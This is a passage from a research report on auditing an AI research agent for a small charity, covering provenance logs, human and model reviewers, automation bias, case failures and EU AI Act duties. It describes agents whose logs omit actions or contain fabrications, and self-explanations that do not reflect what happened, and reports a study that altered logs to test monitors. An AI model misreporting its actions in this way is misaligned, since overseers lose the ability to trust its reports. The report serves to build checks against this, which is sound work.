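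Their solution is a second record, kept by a separate program. This program records everything that passes between the harness and the model, as well as the programs the agent starts and the files it changes. Ordinary code then compares this record with the log to find omissions, which appear only in the second record, and possible fabrications, which appear only in the log.

The charity already has part of a second record, because its mail server lists every message sent. Code could compare that list with the agent's log each evening and report any email that appears in only one. The model's supplier may also hold copies of the agent's calls to the model. Dai and colleagues retrieved a supplier's copies of 708 model calls, and all matched the second record exactly.

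### Why the agent should not explain itself

If the policy manager asks the agent why it used the old version of the bill, the agent will probably give a plausible answer. But the model generates that answer after the event, and it may have nothing to do with what happened. The reasons a model states during the run have a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues point out that a model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on stored information it never mentions.

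They suggest labelling each link in a provenance graph according to whether the surrounding software recorded it directly, a person or model inferred it later, or the agent declared it. Declared links, such as citations the model wrote, are the weakest, so the surrounding software should write the times, queries, document hashes and tool results to the charity's log. The log can also include the agent's stated reasons, as Haystack's database did, but they should be labelled as the agent's own account.

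Even a link recorded by software can prove only that the model received the passage, not that the passage shaped the sentence. To test whether it did, the charity could run the summary step ten times with the passage and ten times without it, and see whether the sentence about schools disappears.

### Keeping copies instead of relying on reruns

Repeating a run is a poor substitute for recording it. Agents vary their steps from run to run, and the supplier may have changed or withdrawn the model. A second run that uses the right version of the bill doesn't show that the first run did.

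The sources may also have changed. The document hash would show that a page is different now, but nobody can reconstruct the old page from it. The charity should therefore save a copy of each text the agent used, along with the agent's instructions and its search results, which show what else the agent could have opened.

### Private data and long logs

A full log of an agent that reads internal files is a second collection of confidential material. If the agent summarises a staff complaint, the log may contain the complaint, and the programmers who maintain the log may have no right to see it. Wang and colleagues recommend recording less, restricting access and limiting how long logs are kept. They also note that this conflicts with keeping logs tamper-evident, since the deleted material may be what an auditor needs.

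*aiAuthZ* offers a partial solution. Its chain uses a hash of the sensitive text instead of the text, so the operator can erase the text later and the chain still passes its check. An auditor can still confirm that an event took place and what the system decided, but cannot read the erased text.

For public bills, the charity can keep everything. For internal files, the log could hold the document's identifier, its hash and the position of the passage, while the text stays in its original folder under the usual permissions. The charity would then have to preserve that version of the file for as long as it might need to audit the work.

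Nobody on a team of four will read every record. If each morning run produces 60 records, the charity will have 15,000 after 250 working days, and reading them at 30 seconds each would take 125 hours. Code should check every day that each quoted passage appears in the saved document, each bill was the latest version, and each email went to the right people. Staff can then read the records that fail, a small random sample of the rest, and any they need to investigate a complaint.

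### Do better records help people find errors?

The evidence suggests that records help people understand what an agent did more than they help them notice that something is wrong. In *Hearsay*, three AI models acted as auditors of coding runs. They could name the fault that the agent had been working on in at most 17 percent of runs when given only the final code, and in 74 to 91 percent when given the agent's log. Part of that gain may come from two other items in the material, the output of the failed test and a list of code changes.

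The same auditors did much worse when the researchers altered the logs. Two of the models flagged about half of the altered logs. The third flagged 85 percent of them, but also 42 percent of the unaltered logs. A panel of people flagged 37 percent of the altered logs and 10 percent of the unaltered ones.

Using code to compare the log with the second record worked far better. In one test, this comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but its false alarms are hard to judge because the researchers wrote some of the exceptions after seeing the logs. In another test, they fixed the rules in advance, and the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and reported no fabrications in 84 unaltered logs. Both tests used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the figures may not apply to a long research run. Giving the models the second record to read did not make them better at naming faults, which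 suggests that its value lies in the automatic comparison.

Linking claims to evidence has also had disappointing results so far. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 researchers at NASA edited AI-written text about scientific papers. For one task, the software split the AI's answers into separate claims, matched them with evidence in the papers, and marked unsupported claims and omissions. For the other, it showed ordinary source citations. Participants trusted the AI less on average with the detailed links (3.68 against 4.22 on a 7-point scale), but they changed about as much of the text with both. They had about 20 minutes per task, and the extra information cluttered the screen.

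In a smaller study, *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people rated the passages a system offered as support for an AI's answers and judged that they contained the right amount of information 82 percent of the time. Neither study counted how many errors people found. The charity could count them by planting errors in 20 old emails and asking two policy officers to find them, each with the full records for ten emails and only ordinary links for the other ten.

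## Do human reviewers catch an agent's mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some of an agent's mistakes, but recent experiments and documented failures give little reason to assume they catch most. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Reviewers may also be short of time or share the writer's assumptions, and they usually can't see what the agent left out. The best-documented failures involve assistants rather than agents, but the reviewers also had to decide whether a finished text was right.

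### West Midlands Police and a match that never took place

In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police advised Birmingham's safety advisory group on a football match to be held in the city on 6 November between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The group recommends safety conditions for public events. Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, examined the force's advice in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, using about 200 documents and 20 interviews. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) adds evidence from parliamentary hearings and confidential police papers.

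| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | An officer asks Dutch police about the violence around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in November 2024 |
| 10 October | A police commander sends the group's chair a letter with inaccurate claims, some of them from an AI search |
| 16 October | The group advises that no Maccabi fans should attend |
| 24 October | The group meets again and receives a written police report, which mentions a match between Maccabi and West Ham United in November 2023 that never took place |
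| 1 December | The chief constable tells MPs that the match came from "social media scraping", not an AI search |
| 6 January 2026 | He tells them that the force does not use AI and that the match came from a Google search |
| 12 January | He writes to the committee to say that it came from Microsoft Copilot |

Copilot was used here as an assistant to answer a query, so a person had to read the answer and put it in the report. The group had not seen the claim about West Ham when it gave its advice on 16 October. AI output may still have influenced that advice, because the committee found that some of the claims in the letter of 10 October came from an AI search. The report of 24 October also mattered, because the group's chair intended to use it for a completely fresh decision.

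The force had intelligence staff whose job included validating such material, but some of the report's contents never went through them, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing it. The report was still approved at the most senior level of the force. Anyone who looked up West Ham's fixtures would have found the error within a minute or two.

People caused much of the harm. Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report and attributes only the one about the match to Copilot, although the committee also traced some of the claims about Amsterdam to Copilot. The report gave the number of Dutch officers deployed as 5,000. The figure in the force's own records was about 2,000, and the Dutch police told inspectors that the true figure was 1,200. According to the report, Maccabi fans had also thrown members of the public into the river, but the Dutch police said that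 people apparently from a pro-Palestinian group had thrown a Maccabi supporter into a canal.

Most of these errors made the Maccabi fans look more dangerous than the evidence did. Cooke put this down to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already believes, and the committee agreed. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism influenced the recommendation. A reviewer who shares the writer's beliefs is a weak check on this kind of error, because the false claims will seem plausible to both.

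Poor records made the errors harder to investigate. Nobody recorded the meeting with the Dutch police, and the officer who attended turned his handwritten notes into an email and disposed of the originals, so inspectors couldn't establish what the Dutch had said. The use of Copilot was unauthorised, and although some people in the force knew about it by 6 January, nobody had told the chief constable. The Home Affairs Committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled it, but criticised him for not examining the evidence before he testified. If the force had recorded the source of each sentence, he could have given the right answer the first time.

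### Invented references in South Africa's AI policy

South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national policy on AI on 25 March 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April. The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy* reports that the news outlet News24 then found at least six invented articles among the draft's 67 academic references. The journals were real, but editors at three of them confirmed that they had never published the articles.

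The communications minister withdrew the draft in late April. In a statement reproduced in Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All*, he said the "most plausible explanation" was that the drafters had included AI-generated citations without verifying them.

The draft passed through civil servants, a minister and the cabinet before publication. Ministers consider whether a policy is good and probably assume officials have checked the references. When several people approve a document, each can easily assume that someone else has checked the facts, so one named person should be responsible for checking them.

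At two minutes per reference, one official could have looked up all 67 in about two and a quarter hours. Finding a single invented article would have been reason enough to check the rest, and a random sample of ten references would have had a 64 percent chance of including at least one of the six. A sample of 20 would have had an 89 percent chance.

### When a draft takes longer to fix than to write

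Checking and fixing an AI's draft can also take more time than the AI saved. The Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers prepare bills for the US House of Representatives, now receives drafts that congressional staff and outside groups have written with Claude or ChatGPT. *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* (Stan, 2026) summarises an investigation by Politico, which spoke to eight current and former officials. An anonymous person who has advised the office on the technology said that it spends more time fixing AI-drafted bills than it would need to write them from scratch. This is one person's judgement rather than a measurement.

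It is plausible that human reviewers miss mistakes in an agent's draft. A lawyer who writes a clause herself knows which existing laws she has read. When she checks somebody else's clause, she has to work out which laws it affects and whether any odd wording is deliberate. If the draft is fluent, she has few clues about where to look for mistakes.

The office was already busy, preparing 30,494 bills in the Congress that ended in January 2025, almost three times the number that members introduced. It has 59 percent more lawyers than in the 116th Congress, which ended in 2021, but their average experience has fallen by 22 percent. Lawyers need years of experience to properly check a draft that AI can produce in minutes.

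The charity should therefore subtract checking time when it measures how much time its agent saves. If the agent saves a policy officer 30 minutes of writing but adds 40 minutes of checking, she would be better off writing the summary herself.

### How many errors reviewers catch

Researchers can test human reviewers by planting errors in AI output and counting how many the reviewers catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44 percent of the planted errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. They caught 55 percent of the largest errors, which were off by four points, but only 29 percent of those off by two points.

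Suppose 50 of 1,000 statements are wrong. If the charity's policy officer were equally good at checking, she would catch 22 and miss 28, so the error rate would fall from 5 to 2.8 percent. She would also query 95 correct statements, and after a few weeks of mostly pointless queries she might become less careful.

Other experiments measure how often wrong advice changes a person's mind. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's advice. In 560 assessments with AI, their estimates crossed a 25 percent threshold 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38, or about 7 percent of all the assessments, replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The AI was right in many of the 560 assessments, so the chance of an expert accepting a particular piece of wrong advice must have been higher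 than 7 percent.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Automation bias occurred in 9.0 percent of cases in one group and 3.9 percent in the other.

Reviewers may do worse in ordinary work than these low rates suggest, because the participants in both experiments gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. Someone who opens a finished summary has no earlier answer to compare it with. The charity could have the policy officer skim the day's list of bills and note the ones that matter before she reads the agent's email.

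### Time, workload, expertise and explanations

The medical experts accepted harmful advice about as often under time pressure as without it, but their estimates were further from the truth when they were rushed.

Reviewers may report fewer errors when each one creates more work for them. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people correcting AI-generated labels showed a weak tendency to do this. Participants who liked AI missed more errors, while those who disliked it were more accurate overall, although they sometimes changed labels that were right. An organisation might therefore be better off with a mildly sceptical reviewer.

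Expertise seems to help when the task is part of the reviewer's job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not used experts doing work that matched their jobs. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the outcome and earned more by finishing quickly. Laboratory results may therefore exaggerate the problem for professionals, although the police commanders in Birmingham were professionals too.

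Reviewers' beliefs about the AI may matter as much as their skill. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) varied what reviewers were told about a drafter that made errors in 30 percent of cases. When they were told the true rate, they consulted the source material at least once in all 40 reviews. When they were told the rate was 3 percent, they did not consult it in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 percent of the briefs.

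Every reviewer in the experiment who looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure corrected it, and the reviewers who didn't look one up let 16 errors through. The reviewers appear to have been language models, so the results may not apply to people. But errors could get through at the charity in the same way. After six months of good emails, the policy officer would have good reason to check less, and would then be less likely to notice if a new version of the model made the agent worse.

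Explanations do not yet reliably help reviewers catch mistakes. The survey covers research on AI that explains its output, and many of the studies still found automation bias. In the *PaperTrail* experiment with NASA researchers, detailed links to evidence lowered people's trust but did not lead them to edit more. An explanation may help a reviewer find the right passage in a source, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

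### What a 23-second check can establish

Consult, a UK government tool, sorts replies to public consultations into themes. It is a fixed pipeline rather than an agent. A model proposes themes for each question, officials revise them, and a model then assigns themes to each reply. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, studied its first live use, on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six officials checked the themes Consult had assigned to every reply, and the median check took 23 seconds. When a member of the House of Lords asked how effective the government's AI tools were, Vallance (2025), in *Electronic Government*, cited that figure as evidence that review was quick.

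Whether 23 seconds is enough depends on what the reviewer has to read. The evaluation gives the average reply length and the average number of changes for each range of checking times.

| Time spent | Average length of the reply | Average changes to the themes |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 seconds | 12 words | 0.07 |
| 10 to 20 seconds | 35 words | 0.49 |
| 20 to 30 seconds | 48 words | 0.81 |
| 40 to 60 seconds | 90 words | 0.95 |
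| Over 60 seconds | 138 words | 1.10 |

A 48-word reply takes 12 seconds to read at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute. That leaves about another 12 seconds to compare it with a list of 10 to 18 themes, which is tight but possible for someone who knows the list. The reviewers spent longer on longer replies and changed the themes of 40 percent of all replies, so they were not approving everything automatically.

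In 23 seconds, a reviewer can check whether a few labels fit a short text on the same screen, but not whether a statement is true when the evidence is somewhere else. To check one sentence about a bill, the charity's policy officer has to open the bill, confirm the version, find the clause and read it in context. If she took only 23 seconds, she would probably be judging whether the sentence sounded right.

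How much the corrections matter depends on whether officials use the full ranking of themes or only the top one. Makinson and colleagues found that the reviewers' changes moved the average theme by about one place or less, an effect they describe as negligible. But on the question they used as an example, the top two themes swapped places. Consult counted 318 replies for one and 277 for the other, while the reviewers counted 250 and 329.

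### Do reviewers agree with the AI because they have seen its answer?

Reviewers who start from an AI's answer may accept choices they would not have made themselves, an effect called anchoring. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) tested a tool that assigns themes to consultation responses. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, the tool scored 0.75 against themes that people had assigned without seeing its output, and 0.93 against themes that people had assigned by correcting its output. The two tests used different consultations, so anchoring may explain only part of the gap.

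The same difficulty affects the largest evaluation of Consult, a trial at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that 125 people checked 87,738 replies, spending a median of 19 seconds on each. They left Consult's themes unchanged for 73 percent of replies. When two people checked the same reply, their final themes matched only 65 percent of the time. *Consult Evaluation* concludes that Consult performs at least as well as a human process.

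That conclusion is doubtful, because both reviewers had started from Consult's answer. Suppose Consult assigns themes A and B to a reply, then one reviewer adds C and the other removes B. Consult's answer is one change away from each reviewer's, while the reviewers' answers are two changes apart, and this would be true even if Consult's answer were no better than theirs. A fairer test would give some reviewers the same replies without any themes selected and compare their choices with Consult's.

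### Where to put the reviewer

An organisation can review each step, review the finished text before release, or check a random sample afterwards. The table gives estimates of what each option would involve for the charity if a run produces 60 records and an email containing ten statements.

| Arrangement | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review at each step | A wrong source or version before later steps use it | Errors among dozens of routine approvals | 30 minutes a day, at 30 seconds per record |
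| Review before release | False statements and wrong recipients | Relevant items that the agent left out | 20 minutes a day, at two minutes per statement |
| Random sample after release | The overall error rate, and whether it is rising | Most individual errors, which readers have already seen | 10 hours a year for 300 statements |

Step-by-step review worked well for Haystack, but a person who has to approve 60 steps every morning will be tempted to approve them without looking. Reviewing only the one or two steps where an error would do the most damage and a check is quick is better. For the charity, that step would be the list of selected bills and their versions, which fits on one screen.

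Review before release suits text that people outside the organisation will rely on. POLITICO's Report-Builder had no such review, and its errors reached paying subscribers. A reviewer's approval means very little if a scheduled email has to go out whatever she finds, so she needs the authority to stop the release, as well as access to the sources and enough time to open them.

Sampling takes little enough work to continue for years, but it can't ensure that an error in any particular email is caught before someone reads it. It suits internal work where errors are easy to correct, and it can show when people doing the other kinds of review have become careless. The trial at the Department for Work and Pensions used this kind of sampling to help officials decide whether to use Consult on the full set of replies.

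### How much a random sample can prove

Suppose a reviewer checks n randomly chosen statements and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and so p ≈ 3/n

With 95 percent confidence, the error rate is below about 3/n. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The last column of the table applies this limit to the roughly 2,500 statements the charity's agent writes in a year.

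| Random checks without an error | Error rate is below about | Wrong statements in a year, at most about |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 250 |
| 100 | 3% | 75 |
| 300 | 1% | 25 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 8 |

A sample of 30 with no errors is still compatible with an error in every email. If the reviewer finds errors, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 4.7/n for one error and about 6.3/n for two, where n is the number of checks. One error in 300 checks therefore puts the rate below about 1.6 percent.

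The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every error in the statements she checks. If she catches only a share d of them, the limit becomes 3/(n × d). With the 44 percent detection rate from *EduPanel*, the limit after 300 checks that found no errors would be 2.3 percent rather than 1 percent. Spending five minutes on each of 100 statements may therefore give a lower limit than spending one minute on each of 500.

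The statements also have to be chosen at random, not by the reviewer or the agent, and should come from many different days. If the agent uses the wrong version of a bill one morning, all ten statements in that email may be wrong, so checking ten statements from one email provides much less information than checking one statement from each of ten emails. The formula treats all errors as equal, so the charity should check every statement that could do serious harm, whatever the sample's error rate.

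Checking a sample can save work when the aim is only to measure how often reviewers disagree with the AI. In the Work and Pensions trial, single reviewers checked 70,738 replies. A random sample of 400 would have given the share that reviewers left unchanged to within about four percentage points. At 19 seconds each, that would have taken about two hours instead of more than 370. Measuring the share for each of the 17 questions with the same precision would have required about 6,800 replies and 36 hours.

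### Why checking the output never finds an omission

When the agent wrongly rejects a bill, the charity's email doesn't mention it, so reviewers can't catch the mistake by reading the email more carefully or by sampling more of these emails.

Consult's reviewers caught omissions only because each screen showed the whole reply next to the assigned themes. In the Scottish consultation, reviewers added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times, which suggests that Consult missed themes more often than it assigned wrong ones. Reviewers also marked about 790 replies as containing a point that no theme on the list covered, while Consult had marked 47.

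Before officials at the Department for Transport approve the list of themes, they read a random sample of the original replies to look for themes that the tool has missed. In tests without human help, the tool found only 75 percent of the themes that people had identified. The officials took an average of 160 minutes per 100 replies.

The charity can also read a random sample of the bills that its agent rejected, but a sample is less informative here than it is for errors in the email. In the earlier example, the agent left out about 2,200 texts a year (184 a month) and correctly reported 144 a year. If the policy officer read 300 of the rejected texts and found nothing relevant, the share of relevant texts among all those rejected would be below about 1 percent. But 1 percent of 2,200 is 22 missed texts, so recall could still be as low as 87 percent. Comparing two independent lists, as described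 in the section on legislation, can give a better estimate with less reading.

### Can another model do the checking?

A second model could read every statement and every source without getting tired, but it helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose five statements in every 100 are wrong. If the second model catches 80 percent of the errors, one remains. If it misses most of them because it makes the same mistakes as the agent, and catches only 20 percent, four remain, and readers may trust the email more because it was checked.

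Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six models the text of 15 Romanian legislative proposals and asked each to write the likely official reasons for the change. A judge model then scored the 450 results from 1 to 5 by comparing them with the real explanatory documents.

The judge never gave a score below 3. It gave one model 4 out of 5 for coverage of the arguments in 97 percent of cases. Longer texts tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.56. This may be partly because the better models wrote more, but the judge may also have given higher scores for length itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 4.09 for factual accuracy, although its texts contained faults such as invented article numbers and wrong dates. Lucau and Voicu conclude that the judge captures the structure of a text but "misses factual precision".

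The study used single prompts rather than agents, and its models are no longer the newest. It also had no human scores to compare with the judge's, so it can't show how often the judge was wrong. But the charity most needs to catch errors like an invented article number, and a score of four out of five would not reveal one.

Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asks whether models can tell which rules need judgement. A fixed check can settle some rules, such as comparing dates to see whether a company has kept its logs for 24 months. Others require someone to decide, such as whether a disclosure is "adequate". Four models sorted 832 such conditions into the two types and agreed almost perfectly on the obvious ones.

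The four models disagreed widely about which conditions from the EU's AI Act and American financial guidance were suitable for a fixed check. Of 231 conditions, GPT-4o classed 41 as suitable and Llama 3.1 classed 145. On 73 conditions from the rules of a working credit agent, all four models made the same kind of error, treating too many judgement calls as simple checks. When all four agreed that a fixed check would do, they were right 97 percent of the time on the regulations but only 83 percent on the agent's rules.

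Rhodes wrote automatic checks for conditions in the AI Act and compared their results with a judge model's. Checks that agreed with the judge more often in one set of cases also did so in the next, but the share of conditions suited to a fixed check did not rise steadily. Agreement with another model doesn't prove that a check is right, because two models can misunderstand a rule in the same way.

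The evidence is limited because a model supplied most of the reference answers for the regulations, and the credit agent's rules included only 24 conditions that needed judgement. However, a person sorted 53 of the financial rules, and the models disagreed about those too. A newer reasoning model did no better and treated 92 percent of the 24 conditions as suitable for a fixed check.

The charity can avoid the problem by having a person sort its few rules in advance.

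| Rule for the morning email | Who or what should check it |
|---|---|
| Every quotation appears in the saved text of the bill | Code |
| Every bill is the latest version in the parliament's database | Code |
| The agent has confirmed that it checked the version | Nobody, because the agent writes the confirmation itself |
| The summary is a fair account of the clause | A person who opens the bill |
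| The agent reported every relevant bill | A person who reads a sample of the rejected bills |

The third rule resembles an example from Rhodes, in which the credit agent had to obtain a customer's consent before recording it. Code can easily read a field marked "consent logged", but the agent fills in that field, so the check would only show that the agent recorded consent, not that the customer gave it.

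A model can still serve as an extra filter for the fourth rule. The surrounding software should make it open the source for every statement, since the reviewers in *Counting the Bandages* failed only when they didn't look at the source. The software should also give the model narrow questions, such as whether the clause uses "may" or "must", rather than request a score out of five. The policy officer can then read everything the model flags and a random sample of what it passes. She shouldn't use the model's stated confidence to choose that sample. The Department for Transport examined the probabilities behind its tool's classifications and found that the model gave almost complete certainty to every one, including those that human reviewers judged wrong.

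## What do laws, contracts and official guidance require?

The European Union's AI Act, the most detailed binding law on AI, places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Tools for media monitoring, legislative tracking and internal summaries are not usually high-risk, but they become so when they help an official decide a particular person's case, such as an asylum claim. The rules for uses that are not high-risk come from a disclosure duty in the Act, data protection law, government policies, voluntary guidance and contracts.

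### Are these tasks high-risk?

Article 6 of the AI Act sets out two ways a system can be high-risk (amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The first covers products such as medical devices and has little to do with desk research. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

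| Task | Ordinary use, not on the list | Use that the list covers |
|---|---|---|
| Media monitoring | A daily summary of coverage of school nursing | Profiling a suspect from his posts during a criminal investigation |
| Legislative tracking | A list of new bills and amended clauses | Researching the law for a judge who is deciding a case |
| Internal summaries | A summary of board minutes for a trustee | Assessing staff records to decide whom to promote or dismiss |

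The "democratic processes" entry covers systems meant to influence an election, a referendum or the way people vote. It does not cover an agent that tells a policy team about a bill, even though the phrase sounds as if it includes parliaments.

The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that a system's classification depends on the purpose specified by its provider, usually the supplier. Sales material and instructions count as evidence of that purpose. A buyer who adapts a general assistant to a use listed as high-risk takes on the provider's duties, so a migration office could become a provider by connecting an ordinary chat product to its asylum files.

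The Act can also apply to organisations outside the EU if people in the EU use the output. For example, it could apply to the British health charity's agent if a partner in Dublin used the morning email. Data protection law applies separately whenever an agent processes information about identifiable people, whatever the agent's risk category.

### When a summary feeds a decision about a person

Annex III of the EU AI Act covers systems that help authorities examine asylum applications, including by assessing the reliability of evidence. That would cover a migration office's agent that reads an applicant's asylum interview, searches the news from his home town and summarises whether the two agree. If the agent misses the only local report of the attack he described, the official may not believe him.

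Article 6 has an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they don't materially influence a decision. A provider can use the exception if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already completed, looks for departures from past decisions without replacing human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. Software that sorts the pages of an asylum file by date would probably qualify.

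The agent that compares testimony with news reports would probably be high-risk, because the exception never covers a listed system that profiles people. EU law defines profiling as the automated evaluation of personal aspects, and "reliability" is among its examples. Profiling aside, the provider could call the agent's work preparatory because an official makes the decision, but the summary may be all that the official reads. A provider that does rely on the exception has to document its reasoning and register the system.

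The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) should make such cases easier to settle. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft also covers agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, so a supplier can't count on avoiding the rules by splitting an asylum assessment among several harmless-looking agents. The guidelines will not be binding, but another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, expects national authorities to follow them. The compliance software company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

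The list still leaves gaps. West Midlands Police used Copilot to research a football match, and the resulting report included a match that never took place. The report went to a group advising on whether fans could attend. If a police force in the EU did the same, the use would probably not be high-risk, because the report described a crowd of supporters rather than assessing individuals, and Copilot is a general assistant.

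### Logs and human oversight for high-risk systems

The Act divides the duties between the provider and the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system automatically records events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 14 | Provider | People can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it |
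| 19 | Provider | It keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | It keeps the logs under its control for at least six months, and gives oversight to people with the training and authority to do it |

Six months is a short time to keep logs of legislative work, since a bill can take more than a year to become law. If a council officer disputed one of the charity's sentences after eight months, a log kept only for the legal minimum might already have been deleted. Article 12 sets out what logs are for, but for most systems it does not list the fields they must contain. A provider could probably comply without linking each sentence to its source passage, though an auditor of a research agent needs that link most.

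Article 26 also comes closest to regulating what an agent reads. A deployer that controls the input data must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. An allowlist that limits the asylum agent to newspapers loyal to the applicant's government could fail to meet that requirement.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that reviewers can remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias. This applies particularly when the system supplies information for a human decision, such as a summary. The duty concerns awareness, and the Act sets no minimum for how many errors a reviewer must catch. In one of the experiments described earlier, experts caught fewer than half of the planted errors, so a provider could meet the requirement and still sell a system whose mistakes often get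 through.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them (National Law Review). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The 2027 date is the relevant one for desk research. Once the duties apply, breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

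### When an organisation must label AI-written text

Under Article 50, an organisation that publishes AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that the text is artificial, whether or not the AI system is high-risk. As the law firm COBALT points out, the Omnibus did not postpone this duty, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission published guidelines on the Act's transparency duties two weeks before that date (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*).

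The duty does not apply if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and it has undergone human review or editorial control. An EU charity that let an agent post bill summaries straight to its website would have to label them. If a policy officer reviewed each summary and the charity took editorial responsibility, it could publish them without a label. The morning email to four colleagues needs no label, whether or not anyone reviews it, because the charity does not publish it.

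The exception gives publishers a good reason to put a named person in charge, but Article 50 does not specify how thorough the review must be. A publisher might claim the exception after someone has spent 20 seconds on a page, and readers would see no label prompting them to look more closely. The charity could protect itself by recording who reviewed each text, when, and which version they approved.

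A label also shows only where a text came from. The OECD's public database of AI incidents marks its summaries as AI-generated, which is useful, but readers still have to check the underlying news reports to find out whether a summary is accurate.

### Guidance and rules outside the high-risk list

Several governments and parliamentary bodies have issued rules or advice that could cover desk research. The main ones are the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, a 2025 White House memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI, work on agent standards at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), guidelines from the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), and a European Parliament resolution.

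| Instrument | Applies to | Records and sources | Human review | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK standard | Central government departments and many of their agencies | A public description of each tool in scope, its data and its risks | A description of the human role, with no minimum | Government policy, without fines |
| Singapore's framework | Any organisation that chooses to follow it | Monitoring of agents' actions, and limits on their tools and data | Approval at important steps | None of its own |
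| White House memorandum | Federal agencies | A yearly inventory of AI uses | Required for "high-impact" uses | Agencies must stop high-impact uses that do not comply |
| NIST's work | Any organisation that adopts the results | Standards on security and identity, still in development | No requirement | None |
| IPU guidelines | Parliaments that choose to follow them | Advice on managing data and documenting systems | Recommended | None |
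| European Parliament resolution | Addressed mainly to the EU and its institutions | A call for a right to "algorithmic transparency" | A call for human oversight | None |

The UK standard requires departments to publish facts that outsiders could not otherwise obtain. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public, so an internal research tool may fall outside it. The government still published a record for Parlex, though with the gaps and inconsistencies described earlier. The standard does not provide for an independent check of each record's accuracy.

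Singapore's framework, published in January 2026, is the only one of the six written as a general guide for organisations that deploy agents. It advises them to limit in advance what an agent can access and do, decide when a person must approve an action, and check that this oversight still works as reviewers get used to the system. This advice is close to what the evidence on reviewers supports, but no regulator can penalise an organisation for ignoring it.

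American federal rules, much like the EU's, depend on the stakes. Under them, a use is high-impact when the output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, which would exclude most morning briefings. NIST's voluntary work is newer. Its centre for AI standards asked for advice on securing agents in early 2026, and one reply included the Princeton recommendation to cause faults on purpose during tests.

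The European Parliament adopted its resolution on 12 November 2026 by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). Parliament accepted that AI can help evaluate and simplify EU law but opposed purely automated political decisions. EUbusiness' *MEPs call for scrutiny of AI impact on democracy* (2026) reports that members also want an "AI observatory" inside the Parliament to help committees evaluate AI laws. The resolution is not binding (Haberler, *Avrupa Parlamentosu yapay zekada insan denetimi çağrısını 405 oyla kabul etti*, 2026). Even if it were, it would allow an agent to summarise amendments for a committee, as long as people oversaw the agent and made the decisions.

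### Rules that parliaments set for themselves

An institution's own rules can have more effect than international guidance, because the institution controls its documents and software. Rey reports that Chile's Chamber of Deputies requires a colour-coded declaration of AI involvement on every institutional document. A fully automated document loses its institutional value, and nobody may cite it as an official source, however accurate it is. The penalty is clear and takes little effort to apply. But it gives staff a reason to make one small edit and declare a document partly human, so the rule depends on honest declarations.

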